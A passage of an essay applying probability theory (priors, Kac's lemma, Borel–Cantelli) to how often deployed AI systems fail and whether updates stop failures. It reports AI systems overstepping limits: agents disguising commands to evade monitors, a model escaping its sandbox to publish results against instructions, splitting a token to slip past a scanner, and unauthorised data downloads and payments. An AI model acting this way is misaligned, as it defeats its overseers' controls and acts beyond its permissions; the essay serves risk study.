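*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) shows that if a hypothesis makes success certain, a single failure reduces its credence to zero. The PocketOS deletion therefore rules out the hypothesis that the agent could never delete the database. The deletion may still have been possible only once, for instance because it required a transient state. An engineer with 30 per cent credence in that possibility should give another deletion a probability of at most 70 per cent, even over infinite time.

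A common way to represent ignorance about p is a uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The average of (1 − p)ⁿ over these values is 1/(n + 1). After n clean runs, the probability that the next m are also clean is therefore

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After a million clean runs, the chance of a million more is about 50 per cent, and the chance of nine million more is about 10 per cent. The chance of no failure tends to zero as the number of further runs grows, so the system will eventually fail with probability one.

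This certainty comes from the prior. The uniform prior assigns zero credence to p = 0 because a single point has no length, and no number of clean runs can change that. The earlier prior, which put 30 per cent credence on failure being impossible, led to a different answer about infinite time.

A failure also has a milder effect under the uniform prior. *From Hume to Jaynes* calculates that after n runs with exactly one failure, the next run succeeds with probability n/(n + 2). If n is a million, the next run fails with probability about two in a million, compared with one in a million if every run had succeeded.

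These calculations assume that the runs are independent once p is fixed, and an assessor may doubt that too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines this problem for nuclear reactor safety systems, where the assessor wants to be confident that the probability of failure per demand is below 10⁻⁴. More failure-free tests never undermine that confidence if the assessor accepts that the software might be perfect, but they eventually do if the assessor rules out perfection, because a very long failure-free record is evidence that the tests are not independent.

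In the worst case, an endless clean record has two possible explanations. Either the software is perfect, or it has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ but every test gives the same result, so it passes them all with a probability of 0.9999. Further tests can't distinguish between these explanations. If the assessor began with a 30 per cent credence in perfection and a 1 per cent credence in perfectly correlated tests, the credence in perfection would approach 97 per cent and go no higher. Likewise, a million clean runs of an AI agent on nearly identical tasks might provide little more evidence than a single test.

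## How long the wait would be

Poincaré's theorem gives no time limit for the return to any particular state, so a failure that is certain to happen again may be a second or billions of years away. The argument from repeated trials gives a waiting time only if the value of p is known. For systems that are ergodic as well as measure-preserving, Mark Kac proved in 1947 that the average wait depends only on the measure of the failure set.

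### Kac's lemma

Suppose that T is an ergodic, measure-preserving map on a space of total measure 1, and that A is a failure set of positive measure. For each state x in A, let r(x) be the number of steps that a system starting at x takes to return to A for the first time. Kac's lemma states that the average of r(x) over A is

1/μ(A)

A failure set that takes up a millionth of the state space therefore has a mean return time of a million steps, regardless of its shape or how complicated the map is. In version A of the toy system, the failure set has measure 1/10 and the return takes ten steps.

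For a single ring of states, the lemma follows from counting. If the ring has N states and m of them are failures, one circuit takes N steps and returns to a failure state m times, so the average return time is N/m steps.

The general proof uses preimages again. Let eₙ be the measure of the states whose orbits are outside A at steps 0 to n − 1. No condition applies when n = 0, so e₀ = 1. Since T preserves measure, the states that are outside A at steps 1 to n also have measure eₙ. Those that are also outside A at step 0 have measure eₙ₊₁. The rest, with measure eₙ − eₙ₊₁, start in A and take more than n steps to return.

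A state that returns after five steps takes more than 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps, so it belongs to five of these groups. Adding the measures of all the groups therefore gives the total of r(x) over A. In the sum (e₀ − e₁) + (e₁ − e₂) + …, everything cancels except e₀ and the limit of eₙ. That limit is the measure of the states that never visit A, which is zero in an ergodic system. The total is then 1, and dividing by μ(A) gives an average return time of 1/μ(A).

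Version B, with its two separate rings, is not ergodic. The failure at state 7 still has measure 1/10, but half the states never visit it, so the total is 1/2 instead of 1. The average return time is 1/2 ÷ 1/10 = 5 steps, the length of the ring. Without ergodicity, 1/μ(A) is only an upper limit on the average return time.

For a language model that picks tokens at random, the measure to use in Kac's lemma is the model's stationary distribution. A plain count of states doesn't work because the model's dynamics don't preserve it. A state with a long-run probability of one in a million has an average return time of a million tokens. The lemma doesn't cover transient states, because their long-run probability is zero. For a chat product with independent conversations and a fixed failure rate of p per conversation, the average wait is 1/p conversations.

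### What the average hides

Suppose a system steps through a ring of 1,000 states, of which ten adjacent states are failures. The failure set has measure 1/100, so the mean return time is 100 steps, but no single return takes close to 100 steps. Nine of the ten failure states are followed by another failure, so the return takes one step. From the tenth, the system takes 991 steps to go round the rest of the ring. The mean is (9 × 1 + 991)/10 = 100.

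If the ten failures were evenly spaced, every return would take exactly 100 steps. The long-run share of failures would be the same, but the risk over a limited period would differ. A 100-step deployment starting at a random point contains one failure on average in either case. It always contains exactly one if the failures are evenly spaced, but if they are adjacent, it has only a 10.9 per cent chance of containing any, and about nine on average when it does.

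If the first failure does all the damage, clustering is good, because ten failures in a row are no worse than one and more deployments are left unharmed. But clustering is bad for an engineer who has just seen the system fail, because the next failure is probably one step away. The coding agent that copies a harmful instruction into its own notes would fail this way, once per session until somebody removed the note.

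If trials are independent and p is small, waiting times are approximately exponential, so the probability that a wait is longer than t times the mean is about e⁻ᵗ. About 37 per cent of waits are longer than the mean, 5 per cent are longer than three times the mean, and 1 per cent end within a hundredth of the mean. The exponential distribution is also memoryless, so after a year without a failure, the expected remaining wait is the same as it was at the start.

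A deterministic system can behave in the same way if correlations with its past states fade in much less time than the mean wait, and if one failure doesn't make another likely soon afterwards. The doubling map on the circle meets the first condition. Returns to an arc around an angle that never repeats exactly under the map approach the exponential pattern as the arc shrinks.

An arc centred on 0° does not meet the second condition. Doubling sends 0° to itself and moves nearby angles only a little, so the middle half of the arc is still inside it at the next step. If the arc takes up a millionth of the circle, Kac's lemma gives a mean return time of a million steps. Since the middle half returns after one step, the other half must take about two million steps on average. An engineer who estimated the mean return time from quiet periods alone would overestimate it by a factor of about two.

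The circle that turns by an irrational fraction does not meet the first condition. It is ergodic, so Kac's lemma holds, but its motion is so regular that the return times to any arc take at most three different values. Ergodicity therefore determines the average wait but not the rest of the distribution.

### Zermelo and Boltzmann

The length of the wait settled at least the practical side of an earlier argument about recurrence. Boltzmann had derived from mechanics a quantity that changes in only one direction until a gas reaches equilibrium, which was meant to explain why warm and cold gas mix and don't separate again. In 1896 Zermelo pointed out that, by Poincaré's theorem, a gas in a closed box returns close to almost any state it starts in. So no quantity that depends on the state can keep moving in one direction, for the same reason that a recurrent learning process can't keep improving.

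In a reply published the same year, Boltzmann accepted the theorem but denied that it conflicted with anything people observe, because nobody would live to see a return. He estimated how long a cubic centimetre of gas would take to return roughly to its starting state, and the number had trillions of digits. He compared Zermelo to a dice player who calculates that the probability of rolling a thousand ones in a row is above zero, and concludes that the dice must be loaded because he has never seen it happen.

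The expected wait for a thousand ones in a row is around 10⁷⁷⁸ throws of a die. The returns also cluster, because if the last thousand throws were all ones, there is a one in six chance that the next throw is another one, which completes a new run of a thousand.

Zermelo objected in a second paper that a long wait doesn't explain why the gas is out of equilibrium to begin with. That dispute is about the direction of time and has no counterpart for a deployed AI system. But Boltzmann's distinction between a return that is certain and one that anyone needs to plan for still applies.

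Boltzmann's answer doesn't carry over easily to AI systems. His wait is enormous because he required the whole gas to return close to its starting state, and every extra molecule multiplies the time. An AI system only has to return to its failure set. If one conversation in a million ends in a certain kind of failure, the average wait is a million conversations. How long that takes depends on how many conversations run at once.

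### Many copies

At two billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a billion per query gives about two failures a day, while a rate of one in 10¹⁵ gives one failure in roughly 1,400 years.

Real volumes are at least this large. According to TechRound, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT alone received more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025. The daily total is probably higher now. More recent statements don't give one, but OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at more than a billion, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use it more often the longer they have had it.

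The table below compares that volume with one person who sends 100 queries a day.

| Failure rate per query | One person, 100 queries a day | ChatGPT, 2.5 billion queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | one in 27 years | 2,500 a day |
| 10⁻⁹ | one in 27,000 years | 2.5 a day |
| 10⁻¹² | one in 27 million years | one in 400 days |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | one in 27 billion years | one in 1,100 years |

In the second row, a single user would have to wait 27,000 years for a failure, so whether the system runs forever matters little to them in practice. At the same rate, the whole service will more likely than not have a failure within a day. An engineer worried about rare failures should therefore ask how many copies are running before asking whether they will run forever.

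A failure can come long before the mean wait of 1,100 years in the last row. If the waits are exponential, the chance of at least one failure within ten years is about 0.9 per cent. That is a high risk if the failure is an engineering assistant helping someone build a doomsday device, though it would hardly matter for a harmless mistake.

These calculations assume that the copies fail independently. Ten copies of version A that start in ten different states produce one failure at every step. If all ten start in the same state, they fail together once every ten steps, and the first failure comes no sooner than it would with a single copy. Copies of a language model share their weights, and many share the software around them. If a single event, such as a change to a website that all the agents consult, triggers a shared flaw, thousands of copies could fail on the same day after years without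 a failure.

### Failures that appear on the ten-thousandth try

A direct way to measure which row of the table applies to a real model is to ask it the same question many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety benchmark. One asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. The requests contained no jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get round a model's training.

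They put each request to five models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. They first took a single answer under greedy decoding, then drew 10,000 answers at a temperature of 1. A separate model scored every answer, and they counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 0.75 out of 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
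|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests answered harmfully rose from about five to about 232. A tester who made each request once would have seen the model refuse almost every time. The models' ranking can also change. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but more after about 1,000 answers per request.

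The two columns differ in the decoding rule as well as in the number of answers, so repetition may not account for the whole increase. The scoring model could also be a source of error. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, that alone would produce a figure of about 63 per cent in the right-hand column. It seems to be more accurate than this, at least on Olmo-3-7B's answers, because that model's 17.9 per cent corresponds to no more than about two wrong flags in 100,000.

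Even the 17.9 per cent is high compared with the rates in the previous table. A request that draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries has a failure rate of around 10⁻⁴ per query. However, these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the requests were deliberately harmful. Most people never send such requests, so the failure rate across all of a service's queries would be much lower.

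Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A failure rate therefore depends on the wording of the request as much as on the model. Estimating the rate for a whole deployment requires knowing how it varies across everything users might type.

### Forecasting from a small test

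Jones and colleagues account for this variation by giving each query an elicitation probability, the share of the model's answers to it that show the unwanted behaviour. In a large deployment, most of the risk tends to come from the few queries with the highest probabilities. A test with 1,000 queries will probably not include one as dangerous as the worst in 100,000, so the researchers extrapolate from the test results to forecast the risk at larger scales.

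Their method relies on a pattern in which each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by roughly the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it shrinks to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, giving probabilities of about one in 460 and one in 60. A behaviour that looked negligible in the test would then be fairly easy to obtain from the worst query in a larger deployment.

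Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect this kind of pattern under fairly general conditions. A query's score is −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it.

To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The largest extrapolation was from 100 queries to 90,000, a factor of 900. The forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. They were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones.

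For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, such as "bleach" in an answer about chlorine gas, because they could compute it without generating thousands of answers. They also assumed that the test queries and the later queries came from the same source. Attackers who adapt would break this assumption.

One day of ChatGPT traffic is about 28,000 times larger than a sample of 90,000 queries. The line might stay straight that far, but nobody can confirm that from the sample. The method is most useful as a warning, because if the forecast for next month's traffic is already bad, developers don't need to know whether it is off by a factor of ten.

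### How small a probability anyone can measure

If each answer has probability p of being a failure, it takes about 1/p answers on average to see one, and more to get a usable estimate of p. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) put the number of answers needed to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁵ at around a million. Several groups published methods in 2026 that need fewer answers.

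One approach is importance sampling, in which researchers draw answers from an altered model that fails more often and then correct for the alteration. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000, and the altered model gives it with probability 1 in 10. Each appearance of that answer therefore counts as one thousandth of a failure. It should appear about 50 times in 500 answers from the altered model, which makes 0.05 failures in 500, or 1 in 10,000.

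Angell and colleagues made their altered models by steering, which here meant adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, and their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

It is hard to find an altered model that fails in all the ways the original does. If the original can reach a failure in two ways and the altered model reaches it in only one, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will show it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes the model's weights step by step, checking along the way that no handful of answers dominates the estimate. The method can start without any examples of the failure.

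They tested it on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, all of which they could check by other means. In the setting that was easiest to check, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, even counting the computation needed to alter the model.

The estimates are still rough. On GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million weights, 95 per cent of the estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were within 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16) of the truth on average. For a true rate of 10⁻⁹ per query, that range would run from one failure a week to 40 a day at ChatGPT's volume. The larger of their two models, from the Gemma-2 family, has 2.6 billion weights. Yang and colleagues mention agents that delete production databases as a reason for the work, but they tested simpler events that they could verify, such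 as whether certain tokens appeared in a text.

Other methods break a rare event into stages and estimate the probability of each stage given the one before. A one-in-a-billion event can be the last of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has occurred. Estimating those nine probabilities takes far fewer samples than waiting for the event itself to occur.

Liu and colleagues use this idea while the model is writing. They start many answers at once and pause them at checkpoints. They copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards the failure, drop some of the others, and adjust the weight of each so that the total probability stays the same. The original model writes all the text, and they prove that the estimate is correct on average even if they misjudge which answers are heading towards the failure, though misjudging makes it noisier. The method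 has no fixed lower limit on the probability it can estimate, but for a very rare failure it depends on early signs, which a sudden failure may not give.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply stages to a model's internal activity instead of its text. They estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, but the event is a particular token being the model's first choice, in models with one to four layers. They also found that searching through possible inputs often turns up no failures and so gives an estimate of zero, while a method that recombines pieces of internal activity as if they were independent tends to overestimate. They suggest that auditors of catastrophic risk may prefer the method that overestimates, which seems right, since they would stop looking after an estimate of zero.

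All these methods need access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's answers, so the researchers could test it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They build random prompts with the help of another model and move in stages towards prompts that cause increasingly bad behaviour. As few as 200 prompts can be enough for an estimate. If each stage keeps the worst tenth of the prompts, six stages reach a probability of 10⁻⁶.

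In those two models, Eshra and colleagues measured excessive length, which wastes money but destroys nothing. The probabilities also depend on which model supplies the random prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in actual use. Random prompts are useful for comparing two models under identical conditions, but they don't resemble what people type.

These studies differ in what they treat as random, which limits how far their results can be combined. Angell, Yang and Liu and their colleagues fix the prompt and let the answer vary. Parulekar and Liu, like Eshra and colleagues, fix the decoding rule so that each prompt has one answer, and let the prompt vary. The failure rate of a deployed service depends on variation in both prompts and answers, and for an agent it also depends on the files, tools and websites the agent encounters.

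A failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per query would happen 2.5 times a day at ChatGPT's volume. For a catastrophe, developers would want evidence that the rate is at most something like 10⁻¹⁵ per query, a million times lower than that of the rarest events Yang and colleagues used to check their estimates.

### Zero cases and nineteen cases

Developers can also count failures in real use. In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor, then running on GPT-5.4 Thinking, that covered 99.9 per cent of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The monitor reads the full record of each run, including the commands and the agent's written reasoning. It had caught agents disguising commands and so getting past other monitors, calling other models to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. It had found no real cases of sabotage, scheming (pursuing a hidden aim) or sandbagging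 (deliberately performing badly).

A record with no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate, though it does not show that the rate is zero. If n independent runs contain no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n per run, with 95 per cent confidence. At a rate of exactly 3/n, the probability of n clean runs is about e⁻³, or 5 per cent, and at higher rates it is lower still. Ten million clean runs would give a limit of three in ten million per run, and a developer would need three billion to bring the limit down to 10⁻⁹.

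This limit covers only failures that the monitor would have detected. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. A model that could hide sabotage from the monitor would leave as clean a record as a model that never attempted any. The unmonitored 0.1 per cent came mainly from bespoke or local set-ups, which may not fail at the same rate as the rest. The runs may also resemble one another, in which case n overstates the evidence.

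OpenAI began publishing individual cases on 16 September 2026, when *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. By 16 October the total was 19, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The incidents date from January to 6 October, but most happened in May or June.

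OpenAI labelled two of the four newest reports "critical". In one, an internal model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds without permission. In another of the four, a model used a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made an unauthorised payment. That happened on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September.

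The number of serious failures did not necessarily rise from zero in March to 19 in October, because the two counts use different categories. The March count covered sabotage, scheming and sandbagging by coding agents. The October list covers misalignment in general, which Forlini explains as a model failing to follow instructions or taking actions that its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. It includes models in training and testing, and one that was grading other models. The downloads and the payment could therefore belong on the October list without contradicting the zero in March. A "critical" label in one system also does not correspond to any particular level in the other.

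The dates also don't reliably show when failures were most frequent. The number of published cases more than tripled in a month, mostly because OpenAI found or released older ones. All four of the newest cases happened in June, but OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. With a similar delay, some failures from August and September may not have been found by mid-October. The concentration in May and June could be real if one model or training set-up caused several incidents. Alternatively, OpenAI may have run more agents in those months or searched their records more thoroughly.

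The nineteen incidents are therefore a count, not a rate. If they came from 19 million runs, the rate would be one in a million, and if they came from 19 billion, it would be one in a billion. At a million runs a day, the first rate would produce an average of one incident a day, and the second about one every three years.

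## What updates change

At a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per query, ChatGPT would fail about once every 1,100 years if nobody changed it. But developers change their systems often, and a serious failure gives them a strong reason to do so. Every update replaces the system's map with a different one. Poincaré's theorem is about a single map applied repeatedly, so it doesn't cover a system that receives updates.

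### Failing once under two maps

Version F of the toy system has the usual ten states, with the failure at state 7. At the first step, states 2 and 7 swap places and the other eight stay where they are. The developers then install an update that keeps every state where it is forever.

A system that starts at 7 moves to 2 and stays there, so it fails once and never again. Both maps preserve the number of states in any set, because under each map every state has exactly one predecessor. The state space is finite, and the failure set contains one state. Version F violates only the theorem's requirement that the map stay the same.

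The proof fails at the claim that the preimages of W, the set of failure states that never return, don't overlap. That claim assumes that every step applies the same map, and an update can change the map. In version F, W is {7}, and 2 is the only state that is in W after one step, two steps or any larger number. The preimages are therefore all {2}, so they fit easily into a space of ten states.

Bennett (2025) points out in *The shrinking target and recurrence problem for non-autonomous systems* that a sequence of different maps can fail to bring almost every state back even if each map is ergodic by itself. For example, suppose we rotate a circle by an irrational fraction of a turn very close to a quarter, then by half that angle, then by half of that, and so on. Each rotation is ergodic, because half of an irrational number is irrational, but together they add up to only about half a turn.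 A system that starts in a failure arc 10° wide is about 90° away after one step, 135° after two and 157.5° after three, and it never returns to the arc.

*Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* shows that something similar can happen to two players who learn by following gradients. Each player chooses a number, and with constant stakes the pair of numbers circles the equilibrium forever. In the paper's counterexample, the stakes at time t are 1/t². The motion still preserves area, and the pair stays at the same distance from the equilibrium, but it slows down too quickly to complete a single lap. From time 2 onwards, the total angle it covers is the integral of 1/t², which is half a radian, or about 29°.

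### What survives of the theorem

If every map in the sequence preserves the same finite measure μ, some states must still visit the failure set A infinitely often. Let Aₙ be the set of states that are in A after n steps. Each map preserves μ, so every Aₙ has measure μ(A).

Now let Gₙ be the set of states that visit A at step n or later. Gₙ contains Aₙ, so its measure is at least μ(A). The sets G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on can only shrink, and a state visits A infinitely often exactly when it belongs to all of them. In a space of finite measure, the measure of the states common to a shrinking sequence of sets is the limit of the sets' measures. Therefore

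μ(states that visit A infinitely often) ≥ μ(A)

This is a case of the reverse Fatou lemma. Oberhauser (2025), in *Probability, Measure and Martingales*, shows that for any sequence of events, the probability that infinitely many of them happen is at least the upper limit of their separate probabilities. The measure has to be finite for this to hold. For example, if the map adds 1 to every number on the line and A is the interval from 0 to 1, each Gₙ has infinite length, but no number belongs to all of them.

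In version F the inequality is an equality. Only a system that starts in state 2 visits state 7, the failure state, infinitely often. It moves to 7 just before the update arrives and then fails at every step. Because of the update, a system that starts in 7 fails only finitely many times.

This guarantee is much weaker than Poincaré's. With a fixed map, a system that has failed will almost surely fail again. When the map changes, we know only that a starting state drawn at random according to μ has at least probability μ(A) of leading to infinitely many failures. If the failure set takes up a millionth of the space, that probability could be as low as one in a million. We also can't infer from one failure that a system will keep failing.

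The packing argument still proves a form of recurrence for failure states. *Quantitative recurrence for free semigroup actions* (Carvalho, Rodrigues and Varandas, 2016) shows that, for any sequence of maps from a finite collection that all preserve μ, almost every state in A would return to A if the system entered it at a suitable point in the sequence. In version F, a system that entered state 7 after the update would stay there. The PocketOS agent's deletion came before whatever updates followed, which may not be a suitable point in the sequence, so the theorem doesn't predict whether the failure would recur.

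### Repeating and random schedules

Return is again guaranteed if the maps follow a repeating schedule. Suppose the two maps of version F alternate forever, so that odd steps swap 2 and 7 and even steps do nothing. Each pair of steps then forms a single map that is the same every time and preserves the count, so Poincaré's theorem applies to it. A system that starts at 7 moves to 2 on the first step, stays there on the second, and returns to 7 on the third.

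*Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* uses this device for competitions whose stakes vary with factors such as the time of day or the season. The learning rule changes from moment to moment, but its effect over one period is a fixed map, and recurrence for that map implies recurrence for the players. In one simulation, the strategies of 64 players set the colours of an 8-by-8 grid of pixels. The initial picture disappeared, and a close match reappeared at time 6,226.

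A repeating schedule does not guarantee the theorem's other conditions. In another of the paper's counterexamples, one player's number repeatedly rises steadily for one unit of time, then falls at the same speed for two. It ends each period 1 lower than it began, so the combined map shifts it along an infinite line. The recurrence proof requires an equilibrium that stays the same throughout the period, which keeps the players within a bounded region.

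A repeating update schedule does not necessarily preserve ergodicity either. If the toy system alternates between version A and version A run backwards, a system that starts at 2 moves to 3, then back to 2, and so on. It never reaches the failure at 7, although either map alone would eventually have taken it there.

Return is also guaranteed when the maps are chosen at random. Suppose a coin toss before each step decides whether to swap 2 and 7. As with random inputs, we can include the list of all future maps in the state. This gives one fixed map that preserves the combined measure on states and lists. Carvalho and colleagues conclude that, for almost every list, almost every state in A returns to A infinitely often. The draws needn't be independent, as long as the statistics of the list stay the same over time.

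Version F is one possible list, with heads on the first toss and tails on every later one. It is an exception to the random result, just as 180° was for the doubling map, because the probability of tails forever is zero.

With independent draws, *Recurrence for random dynamical systems* (2009) requires only that the maps preserve the measure on average, so the separate maps don't have to preserve it. Suppose heads sends every state to 2 and tails sends every state to 7. Each map merges all ten states into one, but a measure that gives 2 and 7 a weight of one half each is preserved on average, and the system keeps returning to 7, about every second step.

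### Updates that respond to failures

Software updates don't follow a repeating cycle. The closest they come is a rollback, in which developers reinstall an earlier version because the new one has a fault. A rollback restores the old map and any failures it had, but a company that rolls back once won't alternate between the two versions forever.

Developers choose updates based on what the system has done, so updates aren't random draws from a fixed distribution either. Suppose the toy system runs as version A until it first reaches state 7. The developers then redirect state 6 to state 8, which leaves a ring of nine harmless states. Repeated random draws from a distribution that included the old map would eventually restore it, but the developers have no reason to do so.

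Including the developers in the system does not make the original failure recur. The system's state would then record both the toy state and whether the patch is in place, giving twenty states governed by a single fixed map. That map doesn't preserve the count, because state 8 of the patched system has more than one predecessor, and the original failure is a transient state. Learning from a mistake is a one-way change, much like the contraction of a language model's text towards a smaller set of states, except that someone has arranged it deliberately.

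Real updates also break the assumption that all the maps preserve the same measure. Retraining a language model changes its token probabilities and therefore its stationary distribution. The new model probably doesn't preserve the measure that the old one did.

Updates can also change the failure set. If PocketOS took away its agent's permission to delete backups, conversations that used to end with the backups deleted would produce an error message instead. Connecting the agent to the company's bank account could make previously harmless conversations lose money. The reverse Fatou lemma still applies when the failure set changes, provided that all the maps preserve the same measure. If the failure set has a measure of at least one in a million after every update, the set of states that fail infinitely often also has at least that measure. If the updates shrink the failure set's measure towards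 zero, the lemma doesn't guarantee that any state fails infinitely often.

### Lévy's lemma

Probabilities are easier to carry across updates than preserved measures. The French mathematician Paul Lévy found a form of the Borel–Cantelli lemmas that needs no independence between trials. Let qₙ be the probability of a failure in year n, given everything that has happened by the end of year n − 1, including earlier failures and the updates that followed them. With probability one, failures happen in infinitely many years exactly when

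q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + … = ∞

Mathlib, a mathematics library for the proof assistant Lean, contains a computer-checked proof, outlined in its *Generalized Borel-Cantelli lemma*. The proof uses a running score. Each year, the score goes up by 1 if there is a failure and goes down by qₙ either way. Given the past, the expected change is always zero, so the score behaves like a player's winnings in a fair game. It also never changes by more than 1 in a year.

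With probability one, a score of this kind either settles to a limit or swings without bound in both directions, so it can't tend to plus or minus infinity. It would tend to plus infinity if there were infinitely many failures but the qₙ had a finite sum, and to minus infinity if there were finitely many failures but the sum was infinite. Both cases therefore have probability zero.

The lemma resolves the earlier example of a model with a one in a thousand chance of having a flaw that makes it fail on every query, because Lévy's sum uses the probability of each failure given the record so far. If the first query succeeds, the probability of failure is zero from then on and the sum stays at 0.001. If the first query fails, the probability is 1 from then on and the sum is infinite. In both cases, the sum correctly shows whether the model will fail infinitely often.

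Whether a system that receives updates keeps failing in the long run thus depends on whether its probability of failure falls, and how fast. Updating it after every failure isn't enough. If each fix leaves at least a one in a billion chance of another failure every year, the yearly probabilities add up to infinity and the failures never stop.

### Four schedules

The following table shows four ways a failure rate could develop, all starting at 1 per cent in the first year. Each year's rate does not depend on what happened in earlier years.

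| Failure rate in year n | Sum of the rates | No failure in 100 years | No failure in a million years | No failure ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | infinite | 37% | about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ | 0 |
| 1%/n | infinite | 95% | 87% | 0 |
| 1%/n² | 1.64% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 1%, halving every year | 2% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

The first two systems are both certain to fail, and to keep failing forever, but the second would probably run for a million years without a failure. The sum of 1/n over the first N years grows roughly like the natural logarithm of N, so the probability of no failure in that time is close to N raised to the power −0.01. This probability falls to a half after about 10³⁰ years. For a developer's purposes, the second system is much more like the two below it than like the one above.

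The schedules in the second and third rows are also impossible to tell apart in practice. The probability of a clean first decade is 97.1 per cent if the rate is 1%/n and 98.5 per cent if it is 1%/n². A clean decade is therefore almost no evidence about which schedule applies, although one leads to infinitely many failures and the other most likely to none. Whether a failure eventually happens can depend on failure rates in the distant future, which no record would reveal.

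*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) applies the same arithmetic to nuclear war. It starts with some probability of war in the first year and an annual reduction factor. The probability that war eventually happens goes to 1 if there is no reduction, but with a constant reduction factor, as in the last row of the table, it stays below 1 whatever the starting probability.

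The chance that a system ever fails catastrophically depends especially on how quickly updates reduce its failure rate. If the annual rate starts at 1 per cent and falls by a hundredth of its value every year, the chance of at least one failure over all time is about 63 per cent. Starting at 0.5 per cent instead would lower this to 39 per cent. Keeping the 1 per cent start but making the rate fall by a tenth every year would lower it to 9.5 per cent.

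However, Avenhaus and colleagues also found that the probability of eventual failure goes to 1 if the proportion by which the risk falls itself decreases at a constant rate. For example, a team might cut the failure rate by a half in the first year, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on. The rate would fall every year, but never below about 29 per cent of its starting value. A rate of 1 per cent would level off at about 0.29 per cent, and failure would be certain in the long run. Developers who fix the easy problems first might well see their progress slow in this way.

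### Whether real failure rates fall

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's existing tests missed some of the ways it misbehaved.

In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. It was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but it instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which told participants to submit results to a public GitHub page. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep programs off the internet. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and published its work.

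Earlier models had given up when they met the same kind of restriction, so the sandbox may have had this weakness for a long time without any model being persistent enough to find it. An update can therefore raise the failure rate without introducing a new defect, by making the model better at its job. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects the rate to fall as old defects are fixed.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model from running code that contained an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them while the code was running. In its comments to the user, it openly described this as a way round the scanner. The scanner had worked against accidental leaks but was of little use against a system that could look for ways to evade it.

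After the incidents, OpenAI paused access, turned them into new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long sessions. It also built a monitor that evaluates the whole session, rather than each action separately, and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks between the model's return to limited use and the report of 20 July.

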